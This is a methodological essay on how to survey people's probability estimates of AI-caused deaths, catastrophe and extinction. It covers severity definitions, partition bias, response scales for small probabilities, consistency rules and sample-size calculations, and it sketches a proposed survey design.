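A ladder of deaths can still fail if its definitions don't match. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people who were sceptical about AI risk, most of them superforecasters, and 11 who were concerned about it. They spent eight weeks trying to identify why they disagreed. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, give each group's median for two outcomes before 2100:

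| Outcome | Sceptics | Concerned | Ratio between groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI causes the deaths of more than 60% of humanity within five years | 1% | 32% | 32 |
| AI causes an existential catastrophe | 0.12% | 20% | 167 |

The sceptics' median for existential catastrophe is about an eighth of their median for the less severe disaster, while the concerned group's median is lower by little more than a third. The sceptics evidently thought that humanity would usually be able to recover from the less severe disaster. The apparent gap between the groups therefore depends heavily on which level of harm a survey asks about.

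We can't infer the sceptics' probability that such a disaster would become existential by dividing 0.12% by 1% to get 12%. The two medians may come from different people, and some existential catastrophes would not count as such a disaster. Rosenberg and colleagues defined existential catastrophe as either extinction or an unrecoverable collapse. A collapse meant that the world economy stayed below $1 trillion a year, or the population below one million, for at least a million years, beginning before 2100.

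Humanity could meet that definition without losing 60% of its members in any five-year period. The population might shrink over several decades, or the economy might collapse while most people survived. A respondent could therefore coherently give existential catastrophe a higher probability than a 60% loss within five years. Few would, because these slow routes seem much less likely than a sudden disaster, but a researcher would be wrong to count every such answer as a reversal. The tournament's questions have the same small flaw, since its definition of catastrophe required 10% of humanity to die within five years and its definition of extinction did not.

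If every level of severity is defined by the same quantity, an outcome that meets a more severe definition can also meet the less severe ones. For example, a survey could ask for the probability that AI reduces the human population to less than 40% of its present size by the end of 2100, and the probability that AI reduces it to fewer than 5,000 people by the same date. Any population below 5,000 is also below 40% of the present size, however slowly it declined.

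The AI Impacts question fits a ladder less well, because it also counts permanent and severe disempowerment. AI could permanently take power from humanity and leave nearly everyone alive, so this outcome need not involve one million deaths. A researcher can therefore consistently give 5% for one million deaths and 10% for extinction or disempowerment. In AI Impacts' FAQ, Katja Grace explains that she thinks literal extinction may account for only a small part of the answers, because some respondents mentioned other outcomes in their comments.

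Extinction therefore needs its own level at the top of the ladder, and loss of control needs a separate question. Otherwise, a survey about deaths would miss the concerns of people who expect AI to take over without killing most of humanity. Rosenberg and colleagues' definition also misses these concerns, because neither of its outcomes includes a takeover in which the economy grows and a large population survives.

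### The pull towards equal shares

When a form lists several bands, the list influences the answers. Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective probability assessment in decision analysis*, found that people who divide probability among a set of events lean towards giving each event the same amount. They attribute this to people starting from equal shares and adjusting too little for what they know. The starting point is 20% each with five bands and 10% each with ten.

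The 21.5% for dangerous capabilities is close to the 20% that each of the five levels would get in an equal split, which may be a coincidence. The lowest results suggest more strongly that the experts were pulled toward an equal split. Even when they assumed that governments and companies would make cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks, they gave all 24 risks, including exposure to toxic content, at least a 5% chance of catastrophic harm. If a quarter of each answer came from the equal split and the rest from belief, an expert who saw no chance of catastrophe would still have reported 5%. The broad definition of catastrophe could also explain these answers, and the data can't separate the two explanations because every expert saw the same five levels. The ranking of the risks is more reliable, because a pull toward an equal split would have affected all of them in a similar way.

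Researchers can measure the pull by varying the number of bands at random. *Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables* models a stated probability as a weighted combination of a person's support for the event and a prior belief in equal shares. In a simple version of that model:

stated probability = w × (1/K) + (1 − w) × p

Here K is the number of bands, w is the weight on the equal share, and p is the answer the person would give without the pull. Suppose one group sees four bands and gives extinction a mean probability of 7%, and another sees eight bands and gives it 4.5%. The equal share drops by 12.5 points, from 25% to 12.5%, and the mean answer drops by 2.5 points, so w is 2.5 ÷ 12.5, or 20%. Removing the pull from the first group's answer gives p = (7% − 5%) ÷ 0.8 = 2.5%, and the second group's answer gives the same value.

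This calculation assumes the same weight for both lists. The extinction band must also have the same wording in both, so the extra bands must come from dividing the milder levels. The placement of the bands matters as much as their number. With eight bands and a weight of 20%, the pull adds 7.5 points to the total for at least one million deaths if three of the bands lie above that threshold, and 15 points if six do.

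The same effect may have helped narrow the disagreement between the sceptics and the concerned group. When Rosenberg and colleagues asked about the next thousand years, the median probability of a bad outcome from AI was 30% among the sceptics and 40% in the concerned group. The longer period and the broader range of harms, which included very low well-being, probably account for much of the sceptics' increase. But the form also listed several bad outcomes separately, including extinction that AI causes intentionally, unintentionally or through misuse, so even a small share for each would have added up to a substantial total.

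The bias remains even when people can express their uncertainty. *Partition priming in judgments of imprecise probabilities* reports two studies in which untrained participants gave a lower and an upper probability instead of a single number, and their answers still depended on how many possibilities they considered.

Thresholds and conditional chains have a version of this problem too, because a question about whether something will happen has two possible answers. Craig Fox and Yuval Rottenstreich showed this in 2003 with two wordings of the same question about the weather. People leaned towards one half when asked for the probability that Sunday would be hotter than any other day of the next week, but towards one seventh when asked for the probability that the week's hottest day would be Sunday.

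Someone who knows nothing and relies entirely on equal shares would fill in the three kinds of ladder as follows:

| Form | At least one million deaths | At least 10% of humanity | Extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thresholds | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Four bands | 75% | 50% | 25% |
| Conditional chain | 50% | 25% | 12.5% |

Few people would give extinction a 50% chance for this reason, but even a slight shift toward 50% can bring the answers for different thresholds closer together. Suppose a respondent believes the probabilities for three increasingly severe thresholds are 4%, 1% and 0.2%, but gives 10% weight to an even split. The answers become 8.6%, 5.9% and 5.2%. Rounded to the nearest five percentage points, they are 10%, 5% and 5%, the same as the 2008 survey's medians for superintelligent AI. Participants in that survey can't have shifted their answers this much for every risk, since they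 gave 0.05% for natural pandemics, but they may have done so more for AI, about which they had less evidence.

### Room below 1%

Many people give estimates below 1% for the upper levels of a ladder. If a form can't record values that small, their answers will look flat even when their estimates differ between levels. The table shows how four response scales would record the sceptics' two medians.

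| Response scale | Deaths of over 60% of humanity | Existential catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Any decimal | 1% | 0.12% |
| Whole percentages | 1% | 0% |
| Slider from 1% to 99% | 1% | 1% |
| Multiples of five | 0% | 0% |

An eightfold difference disappears on two of these scales, even though differences of this size matter for decisions. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) gives the example of a major hurricane, where a 0.1% chance may not justify any preparation, a 1% chance could justify a good deal of it, and a 10% chance could mean compulsory evacuation.

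But giving people more room to express small probabilities can greatly change their answers. In the survey of college graduates that followed the persuasion tournament, 912 people answered in percentages and gave a median probability of 2% for human extinction from AI by 2100. When people from the same sample answered as "1 in X", after seeing examples ranging from a coin landing on tails (1 in 2) to a newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million), the median was 1 in 30 million, or 600,000 times lower.

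The median estimate for extinction from any cause also fell, from 5% when people answered in percentages to 1 in 15 million in the "1 in X" format. The risk from AI was two fifths of the total risk in percentages and half of it in the "1 in X" format, so this ratio hardly changed even though both estimates fell by a factor of several hundred thousand. Researchers could therefore find that people respond sensibly to severity in either format and still learn little about how large people think the risk is.

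Grace doubts that the researchers in her survey meant such small numbers. She asks what the many answers of 10% and 50% mean if 5% means something below 1%. This is a good argument against the idea that people merely rounded up tiny probabilities. It is weaker if people use the percentage scale to show how worried they are, because the higher answers could then be inflated too. She also notes that researchers who had thought a lot about the effects of smarter-than-human machines had had more time to compare AI with other rare events, yet their estimates were similar to or somewhat higher than those of researchers who had thought little about them. But people who already worry about AI are also more likely to think about it. Finally, she argues that even if other studies repeated the result, researchers would still have to show that the lower numbers are more reliable.

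The low answers may come from the examples rather than the "1 in X" format. The typical answer for AI was slightly below the chance of a newborn becoming president, so people may have looked for the rarest example and gone a little lower. With a list that ended at 1 in 1,000, they might have answered 1 in 3,000. Researchers could test this by randomly assigning people to four groups, combining either format with either common or very rare examples. If the two groups with rare examples gave the low answers, the examples would be responsible, and if the two "1 in X" groups did, the format would be.

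A slider with a logarithmic scale, on which each equal step multiplies the probability by ten, also provides room for small numbers, but it can distort answers. In *Assessing Human Judgment Forecasts in the Rapid Spread of the Mpox Outbreak* (2024), epidemic forecasts that people drew on a logarithmic scale looked reasonable on that scale, but on an ordinary scale they stretched much too far towards high values. The distortion was greater for later weeks, about which people were less certain. Forecasts drawn on an ordinary scale had little of this skew.

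Those forecasts concerned quantities, so the result may not carry over to probabilities. But an unsure respondent who leaves a slider near the middle will report about 50% on an ordinary scale and about 0.1% on a logarithmic scale that runs from 0.0001% to 100%. A logarithmic scale also has no zero, so people who see no risk need a separate box for that answer.

A typed answer avoids suggesting a midpoint. The form can accept any decimal and immediately display it as both a percentage and odds, such as "0.2%, or 1 in 500". Respondents who typed 2% because it felt small would then see that it means 1 in 50, and could change it before moving on.

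## Should a survey force answers to agree, or let conflicts show?

A form that displays 2% as "1 in 50" helps respondents notice a mistake in a single answer. A form can also compare two answers and react when they conflict. Suppose a respondent gives an 8% chance of human extinction from AI by 2050 and a 5% chance by 2100. The researcher has to decide in advance what the form will do next, and has four main options:

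| Setting | What the respondent sees | What the researcher gets |
|---|---|---|
| No constraint | The next question | 8% and 5% |
| Private flag | The next question | 8% and 5%, marked as a reversal |
| Warning | A message that the answers conflict, with a choice to change or keep them | Perhaps 8% and 10%, or still 8% and 5% |
| Hard rule | An error message until the answers are in order | Perhaps 8% and 8% |

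The first two settings collect the same answers, and a researcher can find reversals in the data afterwards without a flag. A flag identifies them while the respondent is still taking the survey, so the form can add a question at the end for that person, such as whether extinction in 2040 would count as extinction by 2100.

With a hard rule, the result can depend on the order of the questions. Suppose a respondent would answer 8% for 2050 and 5% for 2100, and can't go back to change an earlier answer. If the question about 2050 comes first, the form will reject 5% for 2100, and the easiest way to continue is to enter 8% again. If the question about 2100 comes first, the form will reject 8% for 2050, and the easiest way to continue is to repeat 5%. In both cases, the respondent appears to believe that all the danger comes before 2050.

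### Why force the answers to agree?

A researcher can't draw a sensible curve through 8% and 5%. Researchers often discard such answers. Grace and colleagues, for example, discarded those of 196 AI researchers in 2023. This can distort the results if people who make this mistake tend to worry more about AI than everyone else, or less. A form that caught the mistakes immediately would have kept those answers in the sample.

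Some reversals are also just slips. Someone who types 80% instead of 8% for 2050 would want the mistake pointed out. A respondent who has to fix a conflict may think for the first time about how the two dates are related. A government seeking expert advice presumably wants the answers experts would give after noticing the problem.

A warning has most of these advantages too, because it catches the same slips and prompts the same thought. But a few respondents will keep their reversed answers, and the researcher will still have to decide what to do with those answers.

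### What does a hard rule hide?

Reversals, where someone gives a lower probability for the later date, are part of the evidence on whether people take the time horizon into account. Suppose 1,000 people answer freely, and 700 give a higher probability for 2100 than for an earlier date, 200 give the same probability for both and 100 give a lower one for 2100. If the survey didn't allow reversals, perhaps 60 of those 100 would repeat their first answer and 40 would choose something higher. The researcher would then count 740 sensitive answers, 260 flat ones and no reversals, and couldn't tell which of the 260 would have been reversals.

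A hard rule can make people who ignore the date seem to respond to it. Suppose each person's considered estimate is the same for both dates, but each answer varies randomly around it, following a normal distribution with a standard deviation of two percentage points. Without the rule, answers would rise as often as they fell, so the average change would be zero. If the form rejects every fall and people then repeat their first answer, the falls become zeros but the rises remain. The difference between two such answers has a standard deviation of 2√2, or 2.83 points, so the average change becomes 2.83/√(2π), or about 1.1 points. People would appear to see an extra 1.1 points of risk after 2050 when they see none.

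The rule also doesn't change answers that were already flat. People enter a flat answer deliberately only if the survey asks about the later period separately, which requires them to write 0% for 2051–2100.

A hard rule can also distort the answers of someone who misread the question. If the respondent took "by 2100" to mean "between 2051 and 2100", they believe the total risk by 2100 is about 13%, but the rule would have led them to enter 8%.

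### What happens when economists prevent reversals?

The closest experiments come from research on attitudes to risk, which economists often measure with a choice list. Each row might offer $5 for certain or a chance of winning $20, with the chance rising from 10% in the first row to 100% in the last. Someone who takes the gamble at 40% should also take it at 50%, so a consistent person switches to the gamble and stays with it. Switching back is like a reversal. Some researchers prevent it with a switching list, on which people mark only the row where they would change from the certain payment to the gamble.

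*Elicitation Using Multiple Price List Formats* (Andersen, Harrison and colleagues, 2006) compared ordinary lists with other formats, including a switching list. People were generally averse to risk, but how averse they seemed depended on the format. A format that prevents reversals may therefore change the level of the answers as well as their order.

Showing related choices together can change people's answers. In an experiment reported in *Eliciting risk preferences using choice lists* (Freeman, Halevy and Kneeland, 2019), online workers chose a gamble over a certain payment significantly more often when the choice was part of a list. A survey form that shows several dates together to enforce the right order might similarly change people's estimates for each date.

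Better instructions can prevent most reversals without a rule. Bruner (2011) tested a script, read aloud before the written instructions, which stressed that only one of a person's choices would determine their earnings. The share of people who switched more than once fell from 13.3% to 2.3% with one kind of list and from 25.8% to 6.7% with another. An extinction survey can't use this script because it can't pay people according to the outcome, but it could explain that "by 2100" includes the years before 2050. That explanation would draw attention to the dates, so a researcher who wants to know how people answer unprompted should give it only after the first set of answers.

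Yu, Zhang and Zuo (2021), in *Multiple switching and data quality in the multiple price list*, found evidence that people who switch back and forth misunderstand the task. They also tested a nudge that reduced the switching and improved the quality of people's decisions. A rule that forbids switching back might reduce the switching without improving decisions, because a person who misunderstands the question can still follow the rule.

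Reversals can also show who is likely to make other mistakes. In *Multiple-switching behavior in choice-list elicitation of risk preference*, Chew, Miao and colleagues (2022) found that people who switched in more irregular patterns were more likely to violate first-order stochastic dominance, for example by choosing the lower of two chances to win the same prize. A switching list would have hidden these patterns because it allows only one switch.

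But someone whose answers contain no reversals may still have answered carelessly. Jack, McDermott and Sautmann (2022), in *Multiple Price Lists for Willingness to Pay Elicitation*, warn that people who never switch have high error rates too. Never switching is equivalent to giving a flat answer, and a switching list still allows it.

### Flat answers after a correction

A survey about income shows that correcting every reversal can still leave flat answers. *Using Expectations Data to Study Subjective Income Expectations* (Dominitz and Manski, 1994) describes a telephone survey of Americans in early 1993 about their household income over the next 12 months. Interviewers asked for the percent chance that it would be less than each of four amounts, starting with the lowest. An income below $30,000 is also below $40,000, so the probabilities should not fall as the amounts rise. If a later answer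 was lower than an earlier one, the interviewer pointed this out, and Dominitz and Manski report that the final answers were always coherent.

Of the 489 people who answered these questions, 52 gave the same probability for all four amounts:

| Answer for all four amounts | People |
|---|---|
| 100% | 22 |
| 0% | 15 |
| The same number in between | 15 |

The people who answered 100% or 0% may have expected an income below or above all four amounts. The other 15 are harder to explain, because the survey chose the amounts to fit the range of incomes each person had just said was possible. For example, someone might expect an income between $25,000 and $55,000, then give a 50% chance of an income below $30,000, below $35,000, below $40,000 and below $50,000. Those answers imply no chance of an income from $30,000 up to $50,000, which is most of the range.

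Dominitz and Manski couldn't fit their curves to flat answers, so they excluded all 52 people and analysed the remaining 437. They don't report how often interviewers pointed out a reversal, or what people said before the correction. Some of the 15 may have begun with a reversal and then repeated an earlier number to satisfy the interviewer. The published results can't show whether this happened, but they could have if the interviewers had written down both answers.

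### Are repaired answers more accurate?

Researchers can also repair reversals after the survey by moving the answers to the nearest coherent set. Answers of 8% for the earlier date and 5% for the later one would both become 6.5%. Researchers can test whether such repairs make forecasts more accurate on events whose outcomes are known.

The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome. The outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect forecaster scores 0, someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25, and someone who is always certain and always wrong scores 1.

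Projection is certain to improve the combined score for a reversed pair. If AI has not caused extinction by 2100, the original answers score (0.08² + 0.05²)/2, or 0.00445, and the repaired ones score 0.065², or about 0.0042. More generally, let g be the size of the reversal, and let y_N and y_B be the outcomes of the narrower and broader events. Then:

fall in the sum of squared errors = g²/2 + g × (y_B − y_N)

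The second term can't be negative, because the broader event happens whenever the narrower one does. But for a reversal of three points, the guaranteed improvement in the average score is only 0.000225.

The guarantee also applies only to the two answers taken together, so one of them may become less accurate. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a forecaster who puts a candidate's chance of winning by at least one percentage point at 40%, and by at least five points at 50%. Projection changes both to 45%. If the true probabilities are 40% and 30%, the first forecast was exactly right before projection and is five percentage points too high afterward.

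Researchers have had more success using incoherence to decide whose answers to trust. In *Probabilistic Coherence Weighting for Optimizing Expert Forecasts*, Karvetski, Olson and colleagues (2013) adjusted each person's answers to make them coherent, then gave more weight to people whose original answers had been more coherent. The combined forecasts were up to 30% more accurate than a simple average.

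Collins, Mandel and colleagues (2023), in *The Wisdom of the Coherent*, reanalysed data from 58 of the students in that research. The students had judged related statements on each of 60 topics, such as whether Neil Armstrong was the first man on the moon, whether Buzz Aldrin was, and whether it was one or the other. Collins and colleagues first repaired everyone's answers, to measure the effect of the weighting alone. In the best case, the weighting reduced the average error by 21.4%.

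Weighting answers by coherence worked better for the 30 students who saw related statements far apart than for the 28 who saw them together. On the moon landing, someone who knows that it was Armstrong will answer 100%, 0% and 100% even if the statements are far apart, but someone who is guessing will find it hard to stay coherent without remembering the earlier answers. When the statements appear together, people can make their answers agree without knowing the right one, so coherence is a poorer sign of knowledge. Collins and colleagues suggest that researchers who want to identify knowledgeable people should let incoherence "flourish". A rule that forced answers to agree would make everyone coherent and leave no differences to use as weights.

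This method has also worked for forecasts. *Aggregating Large Sets of Probabilistic Forecasts by Weighted Coherent Adjustment* (Wang, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2011) applied it to nearly half a million estimates about the 2008 US presidential election, from about 16,000 people. Repairing the estimates and giving more weight to more credible people produced more accurate results than repairing alone.

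Weighting answers by coherence is less promising for extinction risk. Nobody knows the probability of extinction the way some students knew about Armstrong, and a respondent who writes 5% for every date and every severity never produces a reversal. Weighting by the order rules would give this person as much influence as someone who had thought carefully about each question. Collins and colleagues describe a similar problem with people who answer 50% for both a statement and its opposite. They also found that a student's coherence on other topics did little to predict their accuracy on a given topic, so a survey couldn't reliably identify the best judges of AI risk by testing their coherence on trivia.

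### Reading the reasons behind a conflict

Yuan and colleagues tested several ways to resolve conflicts between forecasts made by GPT-5.1, an AI model that could search the news. They took 1,587 questions about events such as elections and economic statistics, and had another model write related questions, including broader and narrower versions. GPT-5.1 forecast the answer to each question separately and explained its reasoning. The researchers then trained a smaller model to revise each forecast after reading the related forecasts and their explanations.

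The table compares this method with several alternatives, including versions of the trained model without one of its features. The last column shows how much the total size of the reversals changed.

| Method | Brier score | Reversals |
|---|---|---|
| Trained model | −9.3% | −83% |
| Trained model, with no penalty for inconsistency in training | −9.7% | −37% |
| Trained model, with ten forecasts of one question instead of related questions | −8.9% | −50% |
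| Average of ten forecasts of the same question | −6.6% | −53% |
| Projection | −2.8% | −100% |
| Trained model, without the reasoning | −2.7% | −79% |
| GPT-5.1, told to make its forecasts consistent but not shown its reasoning | +4.0% | −100% |

Lower Brier scores are better, so the two methods that removed every reversal were among the three least accurate. GPT-5.1 made its forecasts perfectly consistent when told to, but they became less accurate. The three most accurate methods all had access to the reasoning, and the differences between them could be due to chance. One of them was not given the related questions, and another was not trained to be consistent. Most of the improvement in accuracy therefore seems to have come from reviewing the evidence a second time, and little from making the forecasts agree. The trained model's advantage over a simple average of ten forecasts, 9.3% against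 6.6%, could also be due to chance.

Researchers can't run the same test on extinction forecasts. If AI causes human extinction, no one will be able to score them. If it hasn't done so by 2100, anyone who answered 0% will score best, even if humanity survived by luck. Yuan and colleagues also needed hundreds of questions with known outcomes to train their model, and they tested it on questions that resolved within months, but no comparable set of outcomes exists for extinction.

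A survey also differs from a forecasting system because it is meant to find out what people believe. A repair could bring a number closer to the true risk but further from the respondent's opinion. Even a coherent set of answers may have started from an arbitrary number, as the students' prices for keyboards and wine did. The experiment does suggest that looking at the reasons for a conflict is more useful than removing it automatically, and in a survey the respondent is the best person to ask about them.

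### Free answers first

A survey can collect both free and corrected answers if it collects the free ones first. Respondents should first answer every question without warnings or rules, with related questions on separate pages. At the end, the form can show them each pair of conflicting answers and ask whether they want to change one, both or neither, and why. It should save the original answers as well as the final ones.

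The respondent who gave 8% and 5% might react in several ways:

| Final answers for 2050 and 2100 | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| 0.8% and 5% | The first answer was a typing mistake |
| 5% and 8% | The respondent mixed up the dates |
| 8% and 13% | The respondent took "by 2100" to mean "between 2051 and 2100" |
| 8% and 8% | The respondent sees no risk after 2050, or wanted to finish quickly |
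| 8% and 5% | The respondent doesn't accept the rule, or didn't read the message |

A hard rule would usually have turned all of these into 8% and 8%, or into 5% and 5% if the questions came in the other order.

The form should also ask respondents to review flat answers, since they may otherwise repeat a number to avoid a warning. For someone who gave 5% for both dates, it could ask, "Your answers leave no chance that AI will cause human extinction between 2051 and 2100. Is that what you meant?" It could also ask some people to review a pair of answers that rose from the earlier date to the later one, so that a review request doesn't imply that an answer was wrong.

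The review has to come at the end because an early correction would affect later answers, as the interviewers' corrections may have done in the Malawian bean survey.

Researchers should use the original answers to measure how people respond to dates and severity, and the final answers to draw curves. They should publish both, because the final answers alone don't show whether someone gave 8% for both dates from the start or first gave 8% for the earlier date and 5% for the later one.

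## What would a full study look like, and how should its results be read?

A survey that collects free answers first and reviews them at the end can also include most of the other tests, if the questions come in the right order. The design below is a worked example devised for this reference, an online survey of the public at the end of 2026. Nobody has run it, and its sample sizes depend on assumptions that would have to be checked in a pilot survey.

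The survey covers three levels of harm: AI kills at least one million people, at least 800 million people (about 10% of humanity), or everyone. Each level has three deadlines, the end of 2030, 2050 and 2100, which makes nine questions. Respondents can type any percentage, including decimals, but can't go back until the last step.

| Step | What the respondent does | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A random half rate their worry about AI from 0 to 10, with no mention of dates or deaths | Test whether expressing worry first changes the estimates |
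| 2 | Answers one of the nine questions, chosen at random | Provide the first-answer comparison |
| 3 | Estimates the chance that a house floods at least once by the same date, if the chance is 1% every year | Test the use of dates when the yearly risk is known |
| 4 | Answers all nine AI questions, and the flood question for the other two dates, on separate pages in random order | Provide the within-person comparison |
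| 5 | Answers questions on other subjects, then one of the nine again | Measure noise |
| 6 | Estimates the risk of extinction in 2051–2100 if humanity survives until then | Provide the remaining-risk check |
| 7 | The other half rate their worry | Complete the comparison with step 1 |
| 8 | Sees the related answers together, and may change and explain them | Find slips, misreadings and deliberate flat answers |

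The correct flood answers are 3.9% by 2030, 21.4% by 2050 and 52.5% by 2100. If the flood estimates rise with the date and the AI estimates don't, people can use dates but either aren't doing so for AI or don't think the later years add much AI risk. The flood question comes after the first AI question because asking it earlier might prompt people to think about time. It uses the same date as that AI question, so respondents still haven't seen a second date.

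Step 4 includes the first question again, but a change in that answer could come from noise or from seeing the other dates. By step 5 the respondent has seen everything, so any change in step 5 is a better measure of noise. If answers change much more between steps 2 and 4 than between steps 4 and 5, the other questions have probably influenced the answers.

### How many people does the study need?

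The study measures shifts in log-odds because, for small risks, a change of a few percentage points can be a large relative change. An event with probability p has odds of p/(1 − p), and its log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. A probability of 5% has odds of 1 to 19 and log-odds of −2.94. Adding 0.5 to the log-odds multiplies the odds by 1.65, which turns 1% into 1.6%, 5% into 8% and 20% into 29%.

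For someone who gives 5% by 2050, the constant-hazard benchmark is 14.6% by 2100, a rise of 1.18 in log-odds. A study that can detect a shift of 0.5 in log-odds can therefore detect a response less than half the size of that rise.

For two separate groups, the number of people needed in each is:

n = 2σ²(z₁ + z₂)²/δ²

Here σ is the standard deviation of people's log-odds and δ is the shift to detect. The value of z₁ is 1.96 for a test at the 5% level, and z₂ is 0.84 for an 80% chance of detecting the shift if it exists (80% power). With σ = 2 and δ = 0.5, each group needs about 251 people.

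If the same people answer both questions, and their two answers have a correlation of ρ, the number of people needed is:

n = 2σ²(1 − ρ)(z₁ + z₂)²/δ²

With ρ = 0.8, about 50 people are enough for the within-person comparison, so the comparison of first answers between groups determines the size of the study. That comparison requires nine groups of 251, or 2,259 people, all of whom also complete the within-person comparison.

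These numbers rise quickly if the assumptions are wrong:

| Standard deviation of log-odds | Each of two separate groups | One group, correlation 0.8 | One group, correlation 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 251 | 50 | 126 |
| 2.4 | 362 | 72 | 181 |
| 3 | 565 | 113 | 283 |

A standard deviation of 2 may be too low. Grace and colleagues report that the middle half of answers to the broadest extinction question in the 2023 AI Impacts survey spanned 19 percentage points. Quartiles of 1% and 20% would fit that span and, if the log-odds are normally distributed, would imply a standard deviation of about 2.4. The span for the 100-year question was 19.9 points, which would fit quartiles of 0.1% and 20% and imply a standard deviation of about 4.1. The implied standard deviations differ this much, despite the similar spans, because 0.1% and 1% are far apart in log-odds.

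Answers of 0% are a worse problem, because their log-odds are minus infinity. Researchers have to replace them with a small number, and the choice of number can affect the result. In the 2018 survey of Americans, 34% of people answered 0% for extinction within 50 years and 20% did so for 100 years. Replacing each zero with 0.01% instead of 0.1% would add 0.32 to the average shift between those horizons, which is more than half of the 0.5 shift this study is designed to detect. Researchers should repeat the analysis with several replacement values and report the share of zeros for each date separately.

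The correlation ρ also needs to be estimated in a pilot. In *The Psychometric Properties of Probability and Quantile Forecasts*, Zhu, Petrov and colleagues (2024) gave 1,147 people several rounds of forecasting questions. People's accuracy in the first and fifth surveys correlated at only 0.26 when they assigned probabilities to fixed ranges, and at 0.58 when they gave values for fixed probabilities. Accuracy can vary for reasons other than unstable opinions, so neither figure can stand in for ρ, but they are a reason not to assume that answers in percentages are reliable.

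### When is a flat result evidence of insensitivity?

If the longer deadline raised log-odds by 0.5, a smaller study with 50 people in each group would have only a 24% chance of finding a significant difference, so a nonsignificant result would not show that people had ignored the date.

People often mistake a nonsignificant result for proof that nothing happened. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, found the words "no effect" in 108 articles from one psychology journal, and almost all of them based that conclusion on a nonsignificant result. Although no finite sample can show that a shift is exactly zero, a study can show that it is smaller than some amount, an idea that *Equivalence Testing and Interval Hypotheses* traces to the statisticians Hodges and Lehmann in 1954.

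To show that a shift is small, researchers choose a margin in advance, here 0.5 in either direction. They then run two one-sided tests, one against a rise of 0.5 or more and one against a fall of 0.5 or more. If both tests reject, the shift lies within the margin. This is the same as checking that the whole 90% confidence interval lies between −0.5 and 0.5.

If the true shift is zero, the number of people needed in each group is:

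n = 2σ²(z₃ + z₄)²/m²

Here m is the margin, z₃ is 1.645 for one-sided tests at the 5% level, and z₄ is 1.28 for 80% power. The study would then need about 274 people in each group, or 55 people if everyone answers both questions and the correlation between their two answers is 0.8. Nine groups of 274 make 2,466 people, about as many as Rethink Priorities polled in 2023. Halving the margin to 0.25 would quadruple these sample sizes.

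Lakens describes four possible outcomes when researchers test both for a difference and for equivalence. The table gives an example of each, with a standard deviation of 2 and a margin of 0.5:

| Observed shift | People per group | 95% interval | 90% interval | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 274 | −0.28 to 0.38 | −0.23 to 0.33 | Any shift is smaller than the margin |
| 0.30 | 274 | −0.03 to 0.63 | 0.02 to 0.58 | Undetermined |
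| 0.60 | 274 | 0.27 to 0.93 | 0.32 to 0.88 | Answers shift, perhaps by more than the margin |
| 0.25 | 1,000 | 0.07 to 0.43 | 0.10 to 0.40 | Answers shift, but by less than the margin |

The data in the second row don't rule out a shift larger than the margin, though many researchers would report them as "no effect of the deadline".

The AI Impacts data show why the margin has to be set before anyone sees the results. The mean answer was 1.8 percentage points lower with the 100-year limit, and the 90% interval for that difference runs from about 0 to 3.6 points. The two questions would count as equivalent with a margin of five points but not with a margin of three, so a researcher who had already seen the interval could reach either conclusion by choosing the margin.

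When researchers have no theory to guide their choice of margin, Lakens suggests setting it at the smallest effect they have the resources to detect. For horizon, the benchmark is a better starting point. A margin of 0.5 means a group counts as insensitive between 2050 and 2100 only if its average answer rises by less than about two fifths of the benchmark shift. Even then, the result describes the group's average response and does not show that anyone made a mistake.

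Researchers should compare whole distributions as well as averages and medians. For each date, they can plot the share of people who answered at or below each probability, then find the largest vertical gap between the curves. To see how often a gap that large would arise by chance, they can shuffle the date labels among respondents thousands of times and recalculate the gap each time. This works even when many people choose the same round numbers. The curves also give the bounds on how many people must be incoherent.

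Some differences in distribution take very large samples to detect. In the AI Impacts survey, 47% of researchers estimated the risk at 10% or more without a time limit, and 41% did so with one. A new study would need about 1,070 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of that size. Other differences are hard to see by comparing separate groups. If the later date doubled half the group's odds and halved everyone else's, the average log-odds would stay the same and their standard deviation would rise only from 2 to about 2.12. The pattern would be clear in the answers from step 4, because half the respondents would have reversals.

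### Four imagined respondents

The next table shows how four people, all equally worried about AI, would answer the survey. The first believes in a steady yearly risk. The second thinks an AI catastrophe would come early and kill everyone. The third writes down a number to express worry. The fourth has the same considered view as the first, but gives noisy answers. In the survey, each person would answer only one version of the first question, but the table shows what they would say to both. It leaves out the middle level of harm.

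| Question | Steady risk | Early and total | Worry as a number | Noisy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worry, from 0 to 10 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| First answer if asked about extinction by 2050 | 5% | 5% | 5% | 9% |
| First answer if asked about extinction by 2100 | 15% | 5% | 5% | 8% |
| Flood by 2050; 2100 | 21%; 53% | 21%; 53% | 20%; 50% | 35%; 45% |
| Step 4: extinction by 2030; 2050; 2100 | 1%; 5%; 15% | 4%; 5%; 5% | 4%; 5%; 6% | 2%; 12%; 8% |
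| Step 4: one million deaths by 2030; 2050; 2100 | 3%; 15%; 40% | 4%; 5%; 5% | 5%; 6%; 7% | 1%; 20%; 30% |
| Extinction by 2050, asked again | 5% | 5% | 5% | 4% |
| Extinction in 2051–2100 if humanity survives until then | 10% | 0% | 5% | 15% |
| Revised answers for extinction by 2050; 2100 | 5%; 15% | 5%; 5% | 5%; 10% | 6%; 15% |

We can learn little about any one person from the first answer alone. Three of the four would say 5% if asked about 2050. Groups of people like the first respondent would give much higher answers for 2100 than for 2050, while groups of people like the second or third would give the same answers for both.

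The person who expects an early catastrophe and the person who reports worry still give almost identical answers in step 4. Their answers differ on the remaining-risk question, where the first answers 0% and the second repeats 5%. But both might instead answer 1%, the first to allow for a small chance of being wrong about the timing, and the second to match their earlier answers of 5% and 6%. Their explanations in step 8 could then be the only evidence that distinguishes them, and people can invent a reason for a number after giving it.

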